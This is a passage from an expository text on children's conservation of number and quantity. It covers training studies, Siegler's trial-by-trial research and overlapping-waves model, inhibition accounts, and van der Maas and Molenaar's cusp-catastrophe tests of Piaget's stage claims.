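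### Whether a short lesson could have taught it

The argument depends most on its third premise. Gelman compares the children with elderly people whom Hornblum and Overton tested. Many of the elderly people failed conservation tasks but improved quickly with a little feedback. They had presumably conserved for most of their lives, so it is natural to conclude that they had the ability all along and were not using it. Five-year-olds have no such history, so their fast response to feedback could come from an unused ability or from a new one that is easy to learn.

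A lesson that contains nothing about conservation would help, and Gold (1978) came close to one. He gave children of about five and a half eight trials with pairs of rows that looked like the rows in a conservation task after the experimenter has moved them. The children counted the items in each row, and Gold asked whether the two numbers were the same. The rows held different numbers, and he did not rearrange anything while the children watched. Of 29 children, 22 then passed one standard number task and 20 passed another. Six weeks later, 22 conserved number, 20 conserved with beads and 19 conserved liquid, and at fourteen weeks the scores were slightly better. Another 19 children saw the same rows and answered the same question without counting first, and none of them conserved on any task at any time.

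Gold thought that the children had merely reinterpreted the question. From counting, they learned that it was about how many there were, and they did the rest themselves. They cannot have been using the shortcut of sticking with the first right answer, since Gold's lesson never rewarded it. Recounting cannot explain the results with liquid either. It is puzzling that none of the 19 control children began conserving over the fourteen weeks. One would expect at least one or two children of that age to do so without help, as untrained children did in Norton's study. The lack of any change in the control group makes the contrast with the trained children look cleaner than it probably was.

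In 1982 Gelman published a study in which she gave three- and four-year-olds much the same lesson. The children counted each of two rows, said how many items it had, and then decided whether the numbers were equal. They practiced on rows of three or four items and were tested on rows of five and of ten, with unequal rows as controls. They did well on both sizes, which surprised Gelman. In 1978 she had written that young children can reason only about numbers they can represent exactly, which for most meant up to about five, and that they have great difficulty judging two rows equal by matching them one to one. Most three-year-olds can't reliably count to ten, so these children seem to have reasoned about the larger rows without knowing exactly how many items were in them.

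Learning a few words does not have the same effect. Holland and Palermo found it fairly easy to teach four- and five-year-olds to use "more" and "less" correctly, but the children's success was unrelated to whether they conserved. If the counting lesson clarified the question, it must have done so by showing children which feature of the rows the question was about.

These results make the third premise plausible for number in many children of four and five. Other studies fit better with the view that training taught children the concept. Orost and Rothenberg (1968), in *The Training of Conservation of Number in Young Children*, worked out a sequence of steps they assumed a child must master to conserve number, and taught it in three experiments with 130 kindergarten children. Slightly older children who already conserved helped as "assistant teachers". The trained children made significant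 gains. Kingsley and Hall (1967) similarly broke weight conservation into a hierarchy of smaller tasks, and their pupils went on to conserve the amount of clay as well. A lesson that builds a concept from its parts should succeed whether or not the child already had the concept, so Gold's lesson, which taught less, is more informative.

Lister's pupils are harder to explain on the uncovering view. She worked in English schools for children then classed as "educationally subnormal", aged 8 to 16 and with IQs between 42 and 81. She tested 317 of them and taught 102 who did not conserve. In her first investigation, on weight, she picked twelve pupils aged 13 to 16 who had answered every question wrong, and taught six of them while the other six waited. She used scales, clay, apples, margarine and other familiar things, explained a great deal, and adjusted the lessons to each child.

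She concluded from the five investigations that the understanding lasted and carried over to new situations. She followed up eleven of the first twelve pupils after eight months, and her later tests included unequal amounts and quantities she had not taught. Some teenagers had handled shopping and food for years and still thought that flattening a lump changes its weight. It seems likelier that they were missing something, which long, varied teaching supplied, than that they had been misreading the question all that time.

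The order of lessons also mattered in Norton's study. She used a task from the Geneva group in which a child sees a road of sticks with bends in it and has to build a straight road of the same length below, sometimes with shorter sticks. The children had two sessions of twelve trials, and nobody told them whether they were right. All three groups saw the same layouts, but those who went from easy layouts to hard ones, or alternated between them, did better on conservation straight afterwards than those who began and ended with the hardest. If training only lets a child show an ability, it is not obvious why the order should matter so much, though a good order might help a child notice what the problem is about. Gelman's sets, which put an easy trial before the misleading ones, had the more effective kind of order.

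On the fourth premise, Gelman and Baillargeon say that a child who benefits from training already has at least part of the relevant capacity, which is a weaker claim than "it was already there." For Gelman, that part is the ability to distinguish changes that affect number from changes that do not, as children did in the mouse game. This matches what Botvin and Murray's newly trained children said, which Botvin and Murray took to be an earlier form of understanding, different from the later one. A five-year-old may well know this distinction and still fail to apply it when an adult stretches a row. Whether to call that child a conserver is partly a matter of words, but learning to apply the distinction is a real change, and the training seems to cause it.

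### Starting level and age

If the Geneva group is right, training helps children who are nearly ready and does little for the rest. Bärbel Inhelder, Hermine Sinclair and Magali Bovet reported this in 1974 from experiments that included the road-building task. The children given that task could conserve number but not length. Many began by making the straight road end level with the bent one, which made it too short. With another layout, the same children would count the sticks and use the same number, even though theirs were shorter. The experimenters asked them to compare their solutions and left them to find the contradiction. Training widened the gaps between the children, and the researchers wrote that "the more advanced a child is, the more he will gain". Inhelder and Sinclair had already concluded that conserving number was a precondition for even partial success in such experiments.

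Charles Brainerd disputed this in 1977. Most of the supporting studies had shown that children who scored well before training also scored well after it, which would be true of any reliable test even if the training did nothing. He compared average gains instead. Children who had not conserved at all gained more in twelve comparisons, and partial conservers gained more in five, but the differences were small. He had too little information to test whether they were reliable. His measure is also flawed, because a child who already passes half the items can improve only on the other half.

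Norton's experiment helps to sort this out, since she measured both how many children improved and by how much. Overall, more of the partial conservers improved, as the Geneva group would expect, but the nonconservers who improved gained just as much. With the two better lesson orders, about the same percentage of nonconservers and partial conservers benefited. Among children who had the poorer order or were merely tested, only partial conservers improved. Lister reached a similar view in a different way, finding that a pupil's response depended on both the starting level and how full the instruction was.

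Partial conservers fit the idea that training uncovers an existing ability, since a second test can be enough for them. The idea is less convincing for children who fail every test, because they need a lesson, and the quality of the lesson matters. Before-and-after scores cannot show what these children do between the two tests, which Robert Siegler later studied by following children trial by trial.

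Age makes a similar difference. Dorothy Field reviewed the preschool training studies in 1987 and found that four-year-olds were more likely than three-year-olds to learn conservation, apply it to quantities they had not been taught, and retain it over the following months. If training only uncovered an ability that every child has from the start, the younger children should have retained what they learned as well as the older ones did. Something relevant must change between three and four, even if it is only that children learn to count well enough to use the lesson.

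## Siegler's 1995 study of learning trial by trial

Robert Siegler, an American psychologist then at Carnegie Mellon University, published his trial-by-trial study, *How does change occur*, in 1995. Like Gelman, he trained five-year-olds who had failed to conserve number. He wanted to know how such children learned to conserve, whereas Gelman had asked whether training could make them do so.

### Why tests far apart cannot show how a change happens

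Two children, Mia and Tom, might both fail a conservation test at five and pass it at seven. Mia may have judged by the length of the row until one afternoon when she saw that moving counters can't change their number, and never judged by length again. Tom may have spent eighteen months sometimes counting, sometimes judging by length, and sometimes noticing that nobody had added anything. Both children have the same results, so the two tests can't distinguish a sudden stage shift from gradual learning. A third test at six would help only a little, because Tom might happen to count that day and look as if he had already changed.

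Siegler and Crowley (1991), in *The Microgenetic Method*, described an approach designed for this problem. The researcher observes individual children throughout the period of change, observes them often relative to how fast they are changing, and analyzes each trial closely to infer what produced the answer. Weekly sessions are frequent enough to study a change that takes two years, but not one that takes ten minutes. Siegler and Crowley thought the method could reveal strategies that children use only briefly on the way to a better one, which a pair of tests would probably miss. They admitted that such studies take a great deal of time and effort.

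Researchers can't predict when a particular child will start to conserve, so waiting for the change would mean testing many children for years. Siegler instead used training to bring on the change while he observed the children frequently. This made the experiment practical, but gave critics a reason to doubt that he was seeing the ordinary course of development.

### Explaining someone else's answer

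The children had four training sessions, and every child heard whether their answers were right. One group received only this feedback. A second group also explained their own reasoning, and a third group explained the experimenter's. Siegler (2003), in *Implications of Cognitive Science Research for Mathematics Education*, writes that children in the third group answered a difficult problem, heard the correct answer, and were then asked, "How do you think I knew that?"

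The children who explained the experimenter's reasoning learned considerably more than either of the other groups. According to a blog post, Isegoria's *Being asked to explain the experimenter’s reasoning produced considerably more learning* (2021), these children got 62% of answers correct over the four sessions, compared with 48% for those who explained their own answers. The averages show that even the better method took time to work, but they include early problems, which children attempted before they had learned much, so they don't show how well anyone was doing by the end.

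In *Is Self-Explanation Worth the Time?*, McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson (2012) point out a common flaw in experiments on explaining. Both groups usually work through the same number of problems, so the group that explains spends more time, and any advantage might come from that extra time. When the researchers gave one group of primary-school pupils additional practice problems instead, explaining had only a modest advantage over the practice.

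Siegler's design partly avoids the flaw, because his second group also spent time explaining and learned much less than the third, so what the children explained must have mattered. Nonconservers who explain their own answer are usually defending a wrong one, and can do so by saying that the row is longer. That reason doesn't explain why the experimenter said "the same", which is what the third group had to explain.

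Siegler's explanation is that the question combines the benefits of two ways of teaching. The child has to work out the logic, as in discovery learning, but does not waste time on wrong conclusions, because the experimenter has already given the right one. In a later experiment on equations, he asked some children to explain both why right answers were right and why wrong answers were wrong. They learned more than children who explained only the right answers, and did much better on problems that looked different from the ones they had practiced.

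These results also bear on the dispute about whether to ask children for reasons. McGarrigle and Donaldson left such questions out of the naughty teddy experiment because they might affect later answers. The results from Siegler's third group show that a question about reasons can change a child's later answers. However, Piaget's usual question was closer to the one Siegler asked his second group, so it may have affected children's answers less than McGarrigle and Donaldson feared.

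### Two separate realizations

Siegler concluded that the children had to learn both that the length of a row does not predict which row has more objects and that the type of transformation does. The transformations were adding objects, taking some away, and just moving them.

Suppose an experimenter starts with two equal rows of eight buttons. If the experimenter spreads one row out, the rows still have the same number. If the experimenter takes a button away from one row and then spreads out the rest, the longer row has fewer. If the experimenter adds a button to one row and then bunches it up, the shorter row has more. A child who has learned only that length can mislead still has to count or guess, but a child who has also learned to consider what the experimenter did to the row can answer all three problems without counting.

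Gelman's original explanation, that training redirects children's attention from length to number, combines these two lessons. Separating them helps explain why feedback alone taught less. A child who picks the longer row and is told this is wrong learns that length didn't work, but not what would have. A child who is asked how the experimenter knew has to look for something the experimenter could have used, most obviously what the experimenter just did to the row.

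The second realization may not have been completely new to them, given how younger children had reacted to a missing mouse in Gelman's game. Siegler's experiment does not show whether his children acquired the idea for the first time or only learned to apply it to the two rows.

### Several kinds of reasoning in one child

The children in Siegler's 1995 study were much less consistent than the word "nonconserver" suggests. The word implies a child with one wrong idea, and Siegler's earlier work had encouraged that picture by classifying children by the single rule that best fitted their answers. For example, a five-year-old might say on the first problem that one row has more because it is longer, count on the second, say on the third that the rows are the same because "you only moved them", and go back to length on the fourth. This child would fail the standard task, although his third answer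 gave the reason Piaget was looking for.

Children can even mix strategies on a single problem. The psychologists Breckinridge Church and Susan Goldin-Meadow showed this in 1986 by watching children's hands as they explained their answers to conservation tasks. A child might say that one glass has more because the water is higher, while shaping a hand to the width of the other glass. The child has noticed the width but does not mention it. Church and Goldin-Meadow found that children whose hands and words often disagreed gained more from training than those whose hands and words matched.

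Siegler similarly found that children who reasoned in more varied ways on the pretest later learned more. The same has held for other subjects. *Learning in Waves*, Bower's magazine report on about fifty microgenetic studies, lists this among the four findings that Siegler thought most consistent. Children who come up with several strategies, including wrong ones, frequently learn more than children who have only one or two, even if those are correct.

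This is surprising if one thinks of wrong strategies as obstacles. Siegler suggests that a child with several strategies can cope with more kinds of problem. Such a child may also be less attached to any one strategy. In research by the psychologist Martha Alibali, children who began with three or more spoken strategies for solving equations were more willing to give up their earlier approaches. Variety may instead just be a sign that a child is already partway to the concept, in which case it would predict learning without causing it. The Geneva group had reported that more advanced children gain more from training, and Ben's third answer does put him ahead of a child who always goes by length.

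One way to find out is to create variety and see whether learning follows. Alibali, McNeil and Perrott (1998) did this in *What Makes Children Change Their Minds?* with 51 fourth-graders who had got every problem wrong on a test with items such as 3 + 4 + 5 = __ + 5. One group solved four more problems in which the equals sign was red, and the experimenter told them to notice where it was. A second group saw the red sign without the instruction, and a third group saw an ordinary sign. None of the children were told whether their answers were right.

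Children in the first group expressed one strategy in words and another in gestures more often than children in the ordinary group did. They also dropped more of their old spoken strategies and produced more new ones in gesture. But almost all the new strategies were wrong, and four weeks later the groups no longer differed reliably in how often words and gestures disagreed. Variety gave these children more strategies to choose from, but without feedback they had no good way of choosing. Siegler's children also received feedback, which may be why those who used varied strategies did so well.

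### The overlapping-waves model

Siegler drew these findings together in a general theory of how thinking changes. *Microgenetic studies of self-explanation* (Siegler, 2009) contrasts this theory with the view behind much earlier research, which the psychologist Robbie Case made explicit in the title of his book *The Mind's Staircase*. In the staircase view, a child thinks in one way for a while and then moves up to the next. In Siegler's model, a child has several strategies at any one time and comes to use some more often and others less. A strategy may become common and then fade, like a wave, while another is already rising.

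The table uses invented numbers to show what this could look like for one child. Each number is the percentage of problems on which the child uses a given strategy, counting only problems where the longer row does not have more objects.

| Month | Says the longer row has more | Counts both rows | Asks whether anything was added or taken away | Guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
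| 3 | 60 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 40 | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| 7 | 20 | 25 | 50 | 5 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | 80 | 0 |

If researchers tested this child only in months 1 and 9, they would probably conclude that reasoning about transformations had replaced going by length, and they would miss the months in which the child counted. If they called the child a conserver once, say, 70% of the answers were correct, the child would "become" one between months 5 and 7, although nothing special happened then. The table also shows that a child can pass a test without having given up the old strategy, since this child still goes by length on one problem in ten in month 9.

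Some of the best evidence for the model comes from arithmetic. Psychologists used to think that children first add by counting from one, later by counting on from the larger number, and finally by remembering the answer. Siegler found that the same first-grader, given the same sum at different times, may do any of the three. Teachers told him that finger-counting was a bad habit. He asked one who discouraged it how often she had corrected the worst offender, and she replied, "How many days have there been in the school year so far?" The children kept counting on their fingers under the desk. Siegler thinks they were right to, because a child who can't yet remember the answer can still get it by counting.

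The strongest evidence against the staircase model is that children often return to an older strategy for a while after discovering a better one, according to Siegler's summary of the microgenetic studies. This seems to conflict with Inhelder's report that the children she followed over time did not return to a level they had left. Both may be right, because she judged a child's overall level at widely spaced sessions, and a child can slip back on single problems while the overall level keeps rising. Still, a Piagetian has to explain why a child who grasps that the number must stay the same would ever judge by length again, whereas this needs no special explanation under the overlapping-waves model.

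Children sometimes change quickly, even in microgenetic studies. Siegler and Zhe Chen watched toddlers try to pull a toy across a table with one of six tools, only one of which was long enough and had a suitable head. Most used three or four strategies, such as leaning forward, asking their mother for help, or batting at the toy with the wrong tool. Two-and-a-half-year-olds who had seen a demonstration or received a hint soon chose the right tool almost every time. Other psychologists have looked for statistical signs of sudden jumps in conservation itself.

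Alibali thinks slow learners may end up with a better understanding. In her studies of equations, the children who changed abruptly were mostly those who began with one or two strategies and then learned a quick procedure for getting the answer. They did much worse on new problems involving multiplication than children who had changed gradually. It is hard to tell whether speed was the cause, because the procedure was itself narrow. Gelman's five-year-olds learned quickly and still did fairly well on liquid and clay, which is a reason to doubt that fast learning is always shallow.

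### Whether dense testing distorts the change

Observing a child often enough to catch a change means giving the child much more practice than usual, which may itself cause the change. In Norton's experiment on length, just taking a second test seemed to teach children something. Children in all three of Siegler's groups also got feedback and heard the right answer repeatedly. His experiment can therefore compare ways of teaching conservation, but it cannot show what the children would have done in those weeks without teaching.

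Frequent questioning might also exaggerate variety. Children change their answers when adults repeat a question, especially if they were unsure the first time. A child asked to explain answers to many similar problems may start giving new reasons because the adult seems to want something different. Repeated questioning cannot explain all the variety, since teachers see children switch strategies in ordinary arithmetic, even when told not to. But it might explain some of it in conservation tasks, where the adult's intentions are harder to guess.

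Another difficulty is that these studies last weeks, while natural change can take years. In her 1995 review *Microgenetic Study of Change*, the psychologist Deanna Kuhn asks whether children can change in this way at any time or only when they are already in transition. If only children in transition can, a laboratory study shows just the last part of a long process. She also asks whether the changes are general or confined to one subject. How much such studies reveal about natural change depends on the answers. Bower reports similar doubts about how well they capture learning outside the laboratory.

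In 2002, Siegler and Matija Svetina compared short-term learning with normal development. They gave six-, seven- and eight-year-olds puzzles that involved completing a grid of pictures, and gave some of the six-year-olds repeated practice over several weeks. The practiced children changed in much the same ways as children normally do between six and seven. That supports Siegler's use of short studies, at least for this kind of puzzle. Conservation may be different, because the typical five-year-old is further from mastering it and has to give up a more tempting idea.

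### Why adults still have to resist the longer row

The overlapping-waves model implies that an old strategy can survive long after a child has found a better one. Olivier Houdé, Grégoire Borst, Nicolas Poirel and their colleagues in Paris make the stronger claim that older children and adults are still drawn to "longer means more", and that conserving number depends on inhibition, or holding that strategy back.

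The rule is tempting because it usually works. *Number Conservation is Related to Children's Prefrontal Inhibitory Control* points out that more objects generally take up more space. On this account, a five-year-old who fails Piaget's task may be able to judge number but not yet able to keep from answering out of habit. *Evidence for an inhibitory-control theory of the reasoning brain* supports this with studies suggesting that even infants know something about number staying constant.

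The main test uses negative priming, a method that *Measuring inhibitory control in children and adults* explains. A person who has just suppressed a strategy should be slower to use it immediately afterwards. Suppose a child first sees two rows with the same number of counters but different lengths, and correctly says that the numbers are equal. Next, the child sees two rows where the longer one has more counters. Length now gives the right answer, but a child who had to suppress "longer means more" on the first problem should answer the second more slowly than a child whose first problem did not require it.

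In 2001, Houdé and Guichart found this delay in nine-year-olds, who are well past the age when children normally pass Piaget's task. In 2006, Daurignac, Houdé and Jouvent found a corresponding effect in the electrical activity of adults' brains, about a fifth of a second after the second problem appeared. If these participants had simply stopped using length, the first problem should not have affected how they handled the second.

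Participants in these experiments never saw a row being stretched, so the experiments tested judgments of number more than conservation. Someone who sees the rows start out equal might not need to suppress anything. *Inhibitory control and visuo-spatial reversibility in Piaget's seminal number conservation task* addresses this objection. Borst and his colleagues showed 13 adults two equal rows on a screen and then spread out the counters in one of them. The brain responses that researchers associate with detecting and resolving conflict were larger after the row was stretched than when the rows still matched. The participants who slowed down most also showed the largest increase in one of these responses.

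The same adults did a second task, in which they imagined the longer row shrinking until its counters lined up with those in the other row. Those who did this faster also answered the conservation question faster after the row had been stretched. This fits Piaget's idea that people conserve by reversing the change in their minds, so adults may both hold back the misleading answer and mentally undo the stretch. But thirteen people is a small sample for comparing individuals, and quick people tend to be quick at most tasks.

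Poirel and his colleagues looked for the same two parts in children. They scanned children's brains during the number task and compared the activity with scores on two other tests. One was a Stroop task, which measures how well a person can ignore a tempting but wrong response. The other required children to repeat digits backwards. Activity in a region at the right front of the brain correlated with the Stroop scores, while activity in a region further back, which is involved in handling numbers, correlated with the digit scores. The researchers concluded that children need both to suppress the length rule and to work with number. These correlations don't show that better inhibition makes a child start to conserve.

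The inhibition account overlaps with Siegler's but differs on what a child has to learn. The children in Siegler's study had to realize that length is a bad guide. The adults in Borst's experiment already knew this and still showed signs of conflict, so knowing that a strategy is wrong does not eliminate it. But a child who suppresses the length rule still needs Siegler's second realization, or must count, to find the right answer.

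Inhibition also doesn't explain why children conserve the amount of clay about two years before its weight, since a flattened ball looks equally misleading in both tasks.

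## Two tests of Piaget's stage claim: related tasks and sudden jumps

Children understand that reshaping clay preserves its amount before they understand that it preserves its weight. This lag counts against one part of the stage claim, that related abilities arrive together. The other part, that each ability arrives abruptly, needs a separate test, because either could be true without the other. Children might acquire related abilities together but gradually, over three years, or acquire each one overnight at a different age.

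### Whether related abilities arrive together

Psychologists test the claim that a stage's abilities appear together by giving the same children several of Piaget's tasks and checking whether those who pass one tend to pass the others. They usually express the result as a correlation, which is 0 when scores on two tasks are unrelated and 1 when they rise in perfect step. Piaget thought that conserving, sorting things into classes and arranging them by size all depend on concrete operations, so the correlations should be high. Gelman and Baillargeon report that most studies found low ones. A 1971 study by Tuddenham found a correlation of only .28 between arranging objects by size and drawing inferences such as "A is longer than B, and B is longer than C, so A is longer than C." Dimitrovsky and Almy found that 134 of 408 children could arrange objects in order, but only 41 could restore the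 order after the objects were mixed up.

Piaget also predicted the order in which some abilities appear. In his 1941 account, the idea of number combines classification with ordering. Someone who counts eight counters treats them as alike, since each counts as one, and as different, since each has its own place in the count. A child who understands number should therefore already understand classes. The standard test of understanding classes is class inclusion, the question about roses and flowers. Most children conserve number at six or seven but do not master class inclusion until nine or ten, which is the reverse of the order Piaget predicted. In 1974, Hamel worked out which tasks Piaget's account ties together and found correlations of .50 to .80 among number tasks, but none of them was related to class inclusion. A study that followed 38 children found no fixed order between class inclusion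 and conserving amount: 13 children passed class inclusion first, 12 passed it second, and 13 passed both together.

The evidence also goes against Piaget's claim about compensation, that no child should conserve liquid without understanding that the higher column is also thinner. He and Inhelder reported that 95% of conservers could predict how high the water would rise in a glass of a different shape, but later researchers found many more exceptions. Lee found that 11 of 15 children conserved but only 6 passed tests of both conservation and compensation. Acredolo and Acredolo found that 37.5% of their sample had patterns of success and failure that Piaget's theory does not allow. They proposed that children first conserve because they notice that nobody added or removed anything, and work out compensation later. Botvin and Murray's newly trained children gave the same reason for conserving,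 which is close to the second thing Siegler's children had to learn.

Piaget's defenders can answer much of this. He had always allowed for time lags, so low correlations do not refute him. He could also be right that abilities in different areas develop in a coordinated way even if his account of where number comes from, which he later abandoned, was wrong. Measurement is another problem, because researchers use different versions of the tasks and unreliable tests lower correlations. If two tests each have a reliability of .6, their correlation will not normally exceed .6 even if they measure exactly the same ability.

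Osherson tried to avoid these problems in 1974 by deriving predictions from the formal logic that Piaget's group had proposed for concrete operations. He used the problems a child had passed to predict which other problems about lengths and about classes the child should pass. Children did about equally well on the two kinds of problem but made different patterns of errors, which suggests that the two kinds don't depend on a single logical structure. But Piaget's group then revised the logic, so even this test was not decisive.

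Gelman and Baillargeon reasonably reply that a defender has to produce an account of, say, number in which other areas of thinking contribute to it. The lag defence is also much weaker for compensation than for weight, because conservation and compensation concern the same glass of water. Some doubt remains, since a child may know that thinner means higher without being able to judge how much higher.

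A more basic objection is that the stage claim is circular. Brainerd (1978), in *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory*, points out that "she fails because she is preoperational" explains nothing if the only sign of being preoperational is failing such tasks. A stage explains behaviour only if it has a cause that researchers can measure separately from that behaviour. His example is the stages of movement in salamander embryos, which the biologist Coghill had linked to changes in the embryos' nerves. Piaget instead offered five criteria for real stages, the most important being that they follow the same order everywhere. Brainerd objects that some orders are built into the tests, because the later ability consists of the earlier one plus something else. Piaget's stages of number seem to be an example. In the first, children cannot match two rows one to one. In the second they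 can, and in the third they can also conserve the match. No child could go through these stages in another order, so finding that order everywhere would be no evidence of stages.

### The cusp model

Han van der Maas, a Dutch psychologist, wrote his dissertation on whether children really make a stage transition in conservation. He recalls a lot of confusion about what a transition was in *Transitions in complex systems*, a chapter of his 2024 Santa Fe Institute textbook *Complex systems research in Psychology*. His supervisor, Peter Molenaar, suggested a definition from catastrophe theory, the mathematics of systems that can jump suddenly even when the things controlling them change smoothly. They set out the approach in *Stagewise cognitive development* (1992) and tested it on conservation in *Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development* (1995).

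Their model, called the cusp, has two inputs. Perceptual misleadingness is how strongly appearances, such as the height of the water, pull a child towards the wrong answer. Cognitive capacity is vaguer, and could mean short-term memory, learning about quantities or general maturation. The output, X, is how well the child does on conservation problems. Here zero stands for guessing, positive values for mostly right answers and negative values for systematically wrong ones. Nonconservers have negative values because they do worse than a child who guesses.

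The child's performance settles where

X³ − aX − b = 0.

The numbers a and b depend on the two inputs. Roughly, a is large when both inputs are strong and so have large, opposing effects. The value of b is positive when capacity outweighs misleadingness and negative when misleadingness outweighs capacity.

The equation can be pictured as a ball in a landscape whose height at X is X⁴/4 − aX²/2 − bX. The ball rolls downhill and comes to rest at the bottom of a valley. The equation's solutions are the places where the ground is level, including the bottoms of valleys and the tops of hills.

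If a = 3, the equation becomes X³ − 3X = b. As X increases, the left side rises to 2 at X = −1, falls to −2 at X = 1, and then rises again without limit. For any b between −2 and 2, three values of X solve the equation. When b is 0, they are −1.73, 0 and 1.73. The outer two are valleys, and the middle one is the top of the hill between them, where a ball could balance but the slightest push would make it roll away. The child is therefore either a nonconserver or a conserver, and both states are stable.

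Suppose b now rises slowly from −3, as it might if the child's capacity were growing. The ball stays in the left-hand valley and moves slowly to the right. When b passes 2, the valley disappears at X = −1 and the ball rolls across to X = 2. If b then falls, the ball stays in the right-hand valley until b passes −2, rather than returning at 2, and then drops from X = 1 to X = −2.

| b | X when a = 3 and b is rising | X when a = 3 and b is falling | X when a = −3 |
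|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2.10 | −2.10 | −0.82 |
| −2.1 | −2.01 | −2.01 | −0.62 |
| −1.9 | −1.99 | 1.18 | −0.57 |
| 0 | −1.73 | 1.73 | 0 |
| 1.9 | −1.18 | 1.99 | 0.57 |
| 2.1 | 2.01 | 2.01 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 2.10 | 2.10 | 0.82 |

With a = 3, raising b from −1.9 to 1.9 moves the child by less than one unit, but a further rise of 0.2 moves the child by more than three. With a = −3, the equation is X³ + 3X = b. The left side always rises with X, so each b has only one solution. The child improves smoothly as b rises and would slip back along the same path if b fell. In general, two stable states exist when 4a³ is greater than 27b², which requires a positive a. The model therefore covers both smooth and abrupt change, depending on how strongly the two inputs conflict.

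Van der Maas and Molenaar use the model to sort children into four groups. When both inputs are weak, children guess or follow some irrelevant strategy. When misleadingness is strong and capacity weak, they are nonconservers, and with the opposite combination they are conservers. When both are strong, the child is in transition and could be in either state. To get a sequence of ages from these groups, Van der Maas and Molenaar have to assume that misleadingness grows first, then capacity, and that misleadingness finally declines. That fits reports that very young children score at chance, four- to six-year-olds below chance and older children above it. From the same assumption they predict, but did not test, that a conserver given a second task to attend to could suddenly fail the conservation task.

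### Signs of a real discontinuity

A jump and a fast smooth climb can look identical in a record of test scores, but they would differ if the cause stopped changing halfway. A child who was climbing smoothly would stay at the halfway score, while a child who was jumping would continue to one side or the other, because no halfway state is stable. Researchers can hardly pause a child's development, so van der Maas and Molenaar look for indirect signs, which the physicist Robert Gilmore had listed for systems that jump this way.

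Two of the signs need only one test per child. The distribution of scores should have two peaks, one for each stable state, with very few scores between them. Two peaks alone are weak evidence, because smooth but rapid growth also leaves most children either before or after the change. Van der Maas still thinks researchers should look for them first, since a real jump ought to produce them. He often looked for two peaks in measures of arithmetic learning and never found convincing ones. He did find them for conservation, both in 560 children's scores on a twelve-item test and in children's predictions of how high water would stand in a wider glass.

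Researchers can see the sudden jump only if they test a child often. The most important sign is hysteresis, which means that the jump up and the jump back happen at different points, as they do at b = 2 and b = −2 in the example. A business card squeezed between finger and thumb behaves this way. It bows to one side, and a sideways push has no lasting effect until it is strong enough to flip the card, which then stays flipped. Hysteresis is easy to miss in a noisy system, because random disturbances trigger the jumps early in both directions and the gap between them closes.

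Variability should also rise as a jump approaches. In the example, the left-hand valley gets shallower as b nears 2, so a small disturbance moves the ball further. In children, this would appear as wavering answers and odd intermediate strategies, which Piaget also described. Siegler's trial-by-trial records contain a lot of this variability, but his overlapping-waves model predicts it without any jump.

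### How averaging hides jumps

If children improve suddenly but at different times, their average score can still rise smoothly. Suppose four children take a six-item test in each of five sessions. A nonconserver gets every item wrong and a conserver gets every item right.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Omar | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
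| Ruth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Piet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Average | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |

The average rises by 1.5 each time, though no child scores between 0 and 6. The usual remedy is to align the children's scores by the session in which each child changed, which here turns the average into a single step from 0 to 6.

Lining up children's records can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making gradual improvement look like a sudden jump. If scores vary by chance from session to session and a researcher lines the records up at each child's biggest rise, the average will have a step in it, because the researcher chose the moments when chance added to real improvement. This is a reason to look at the individual records as well.

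### Siegler's rules and a computer test of conservation

To test children often enough, van der Maas and Molenaar needed a quick test that did not depend on an interview. They built one from a method that Siegler had devised before his 1995 study, mostly with a problem about a balance scale. A child sees a beam with weights hung at various distances on either side of the centre and says which side will go down, or whether the beam will balance. Schapiro and McClelland, in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition* (2009), summarise Siegler's four rules:

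- Rule I: go by the number of weights.
- Rule II: go by the number of weights, but if they are equal, go by distance.
- Rule III: always consider both, and muddle through when they conflict.
- Rule IV: multiply weight by distance on each side and compare.

Siegler could infer a child's rule from which problems the child got right. With three weights on the second peg on the left and two weights on the fourth peg on the right, multiplying weight by distance gives 6 on the left and 8 on the right, so the right side goes down.

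| Problem | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights and distances | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Different weights, same distance | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Same weights, different distances | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| Conflict, side with more weight goes down | Right | Right | Guesses | Right |
| Conflict, side with more distance goes down | Wrong | Wrong | Guesses | Right |
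| Conflict, beam balances | Wrong | Wrong | Guesses | Right |

A child who moves from Rule II to Rule III gets worse at the fourth kind of problem, so a falling score on some items can be a sign of progress.

In liquid problems, height corresponds to weight and width to distance. The computer test showed glasses on a screen, with an arrow to indicate pouring, and the child pressed a key for "this side more", "equal" or "that side more". In one kind of problem, the amounts were equal but pouring made the levels differ. In another, the amounts differed but the liquid was poured into a glass just wide enough to make the levels equal. A child who goes by height gets both wrong, answering "more" to the first and "equal" to the second. A child like Anna, who answers "the same" to everything, gets the first right and the second wrong. The test also had easy problems, in which the side with the higher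 level did have more, to catch children who were guessing.

### The three conservation experiments

Van der Maas and Molenaar first checked that the computer test measured the same thing as the usual interview. They gave both to 94 children aged 6 to 11. The scores correlated at .75, and the two tests were about equally hard. Both tests classified 79 of the 94 children the same way, as conservers or nonconservers.

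They then put a computer in each of four classes at one school and followed 101 children aged about six to ten for seven months, in 11 sessions. Of these children, 42 were consistent nonconservers, 20 were consistent conservers, 8 mostly guessed or fitted no group, and 31 used both the height rule and the conserving answer at some point. Of those 31, 24 improved sharply between one session and the next, about three weeks apart. One child jumped within a single session, during a pause of about thirty seconds between two parts of the test. That child had answered as a nonconserver in every earlier session and answered as a conserver in every later one. The other 70 or so children stayed near their starting level.

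Van der Maas and Molenaar lined up the 24 records at the jump and found that a step and a steady trend together accounted for 88% of the variation in scores, with the trend contributing almost nothing. The fit was good partly because they had selected children with sharp rises and then aligned the records on the rise. But selection and alignment do not easily explain the individual records, particularly the flat stretches before and after the jump. A child who gradually used better strategies more often should have had intermediate scores for several sessions, as the child in the overlapping-waves table did. However, about a quarter of the expected session records were missing, and van der Maas and Molenaar concede that a smooth but rapid climb could fit in the gap between sessions. The sudden jump was the best supported of the signs, but it was not conclusive.

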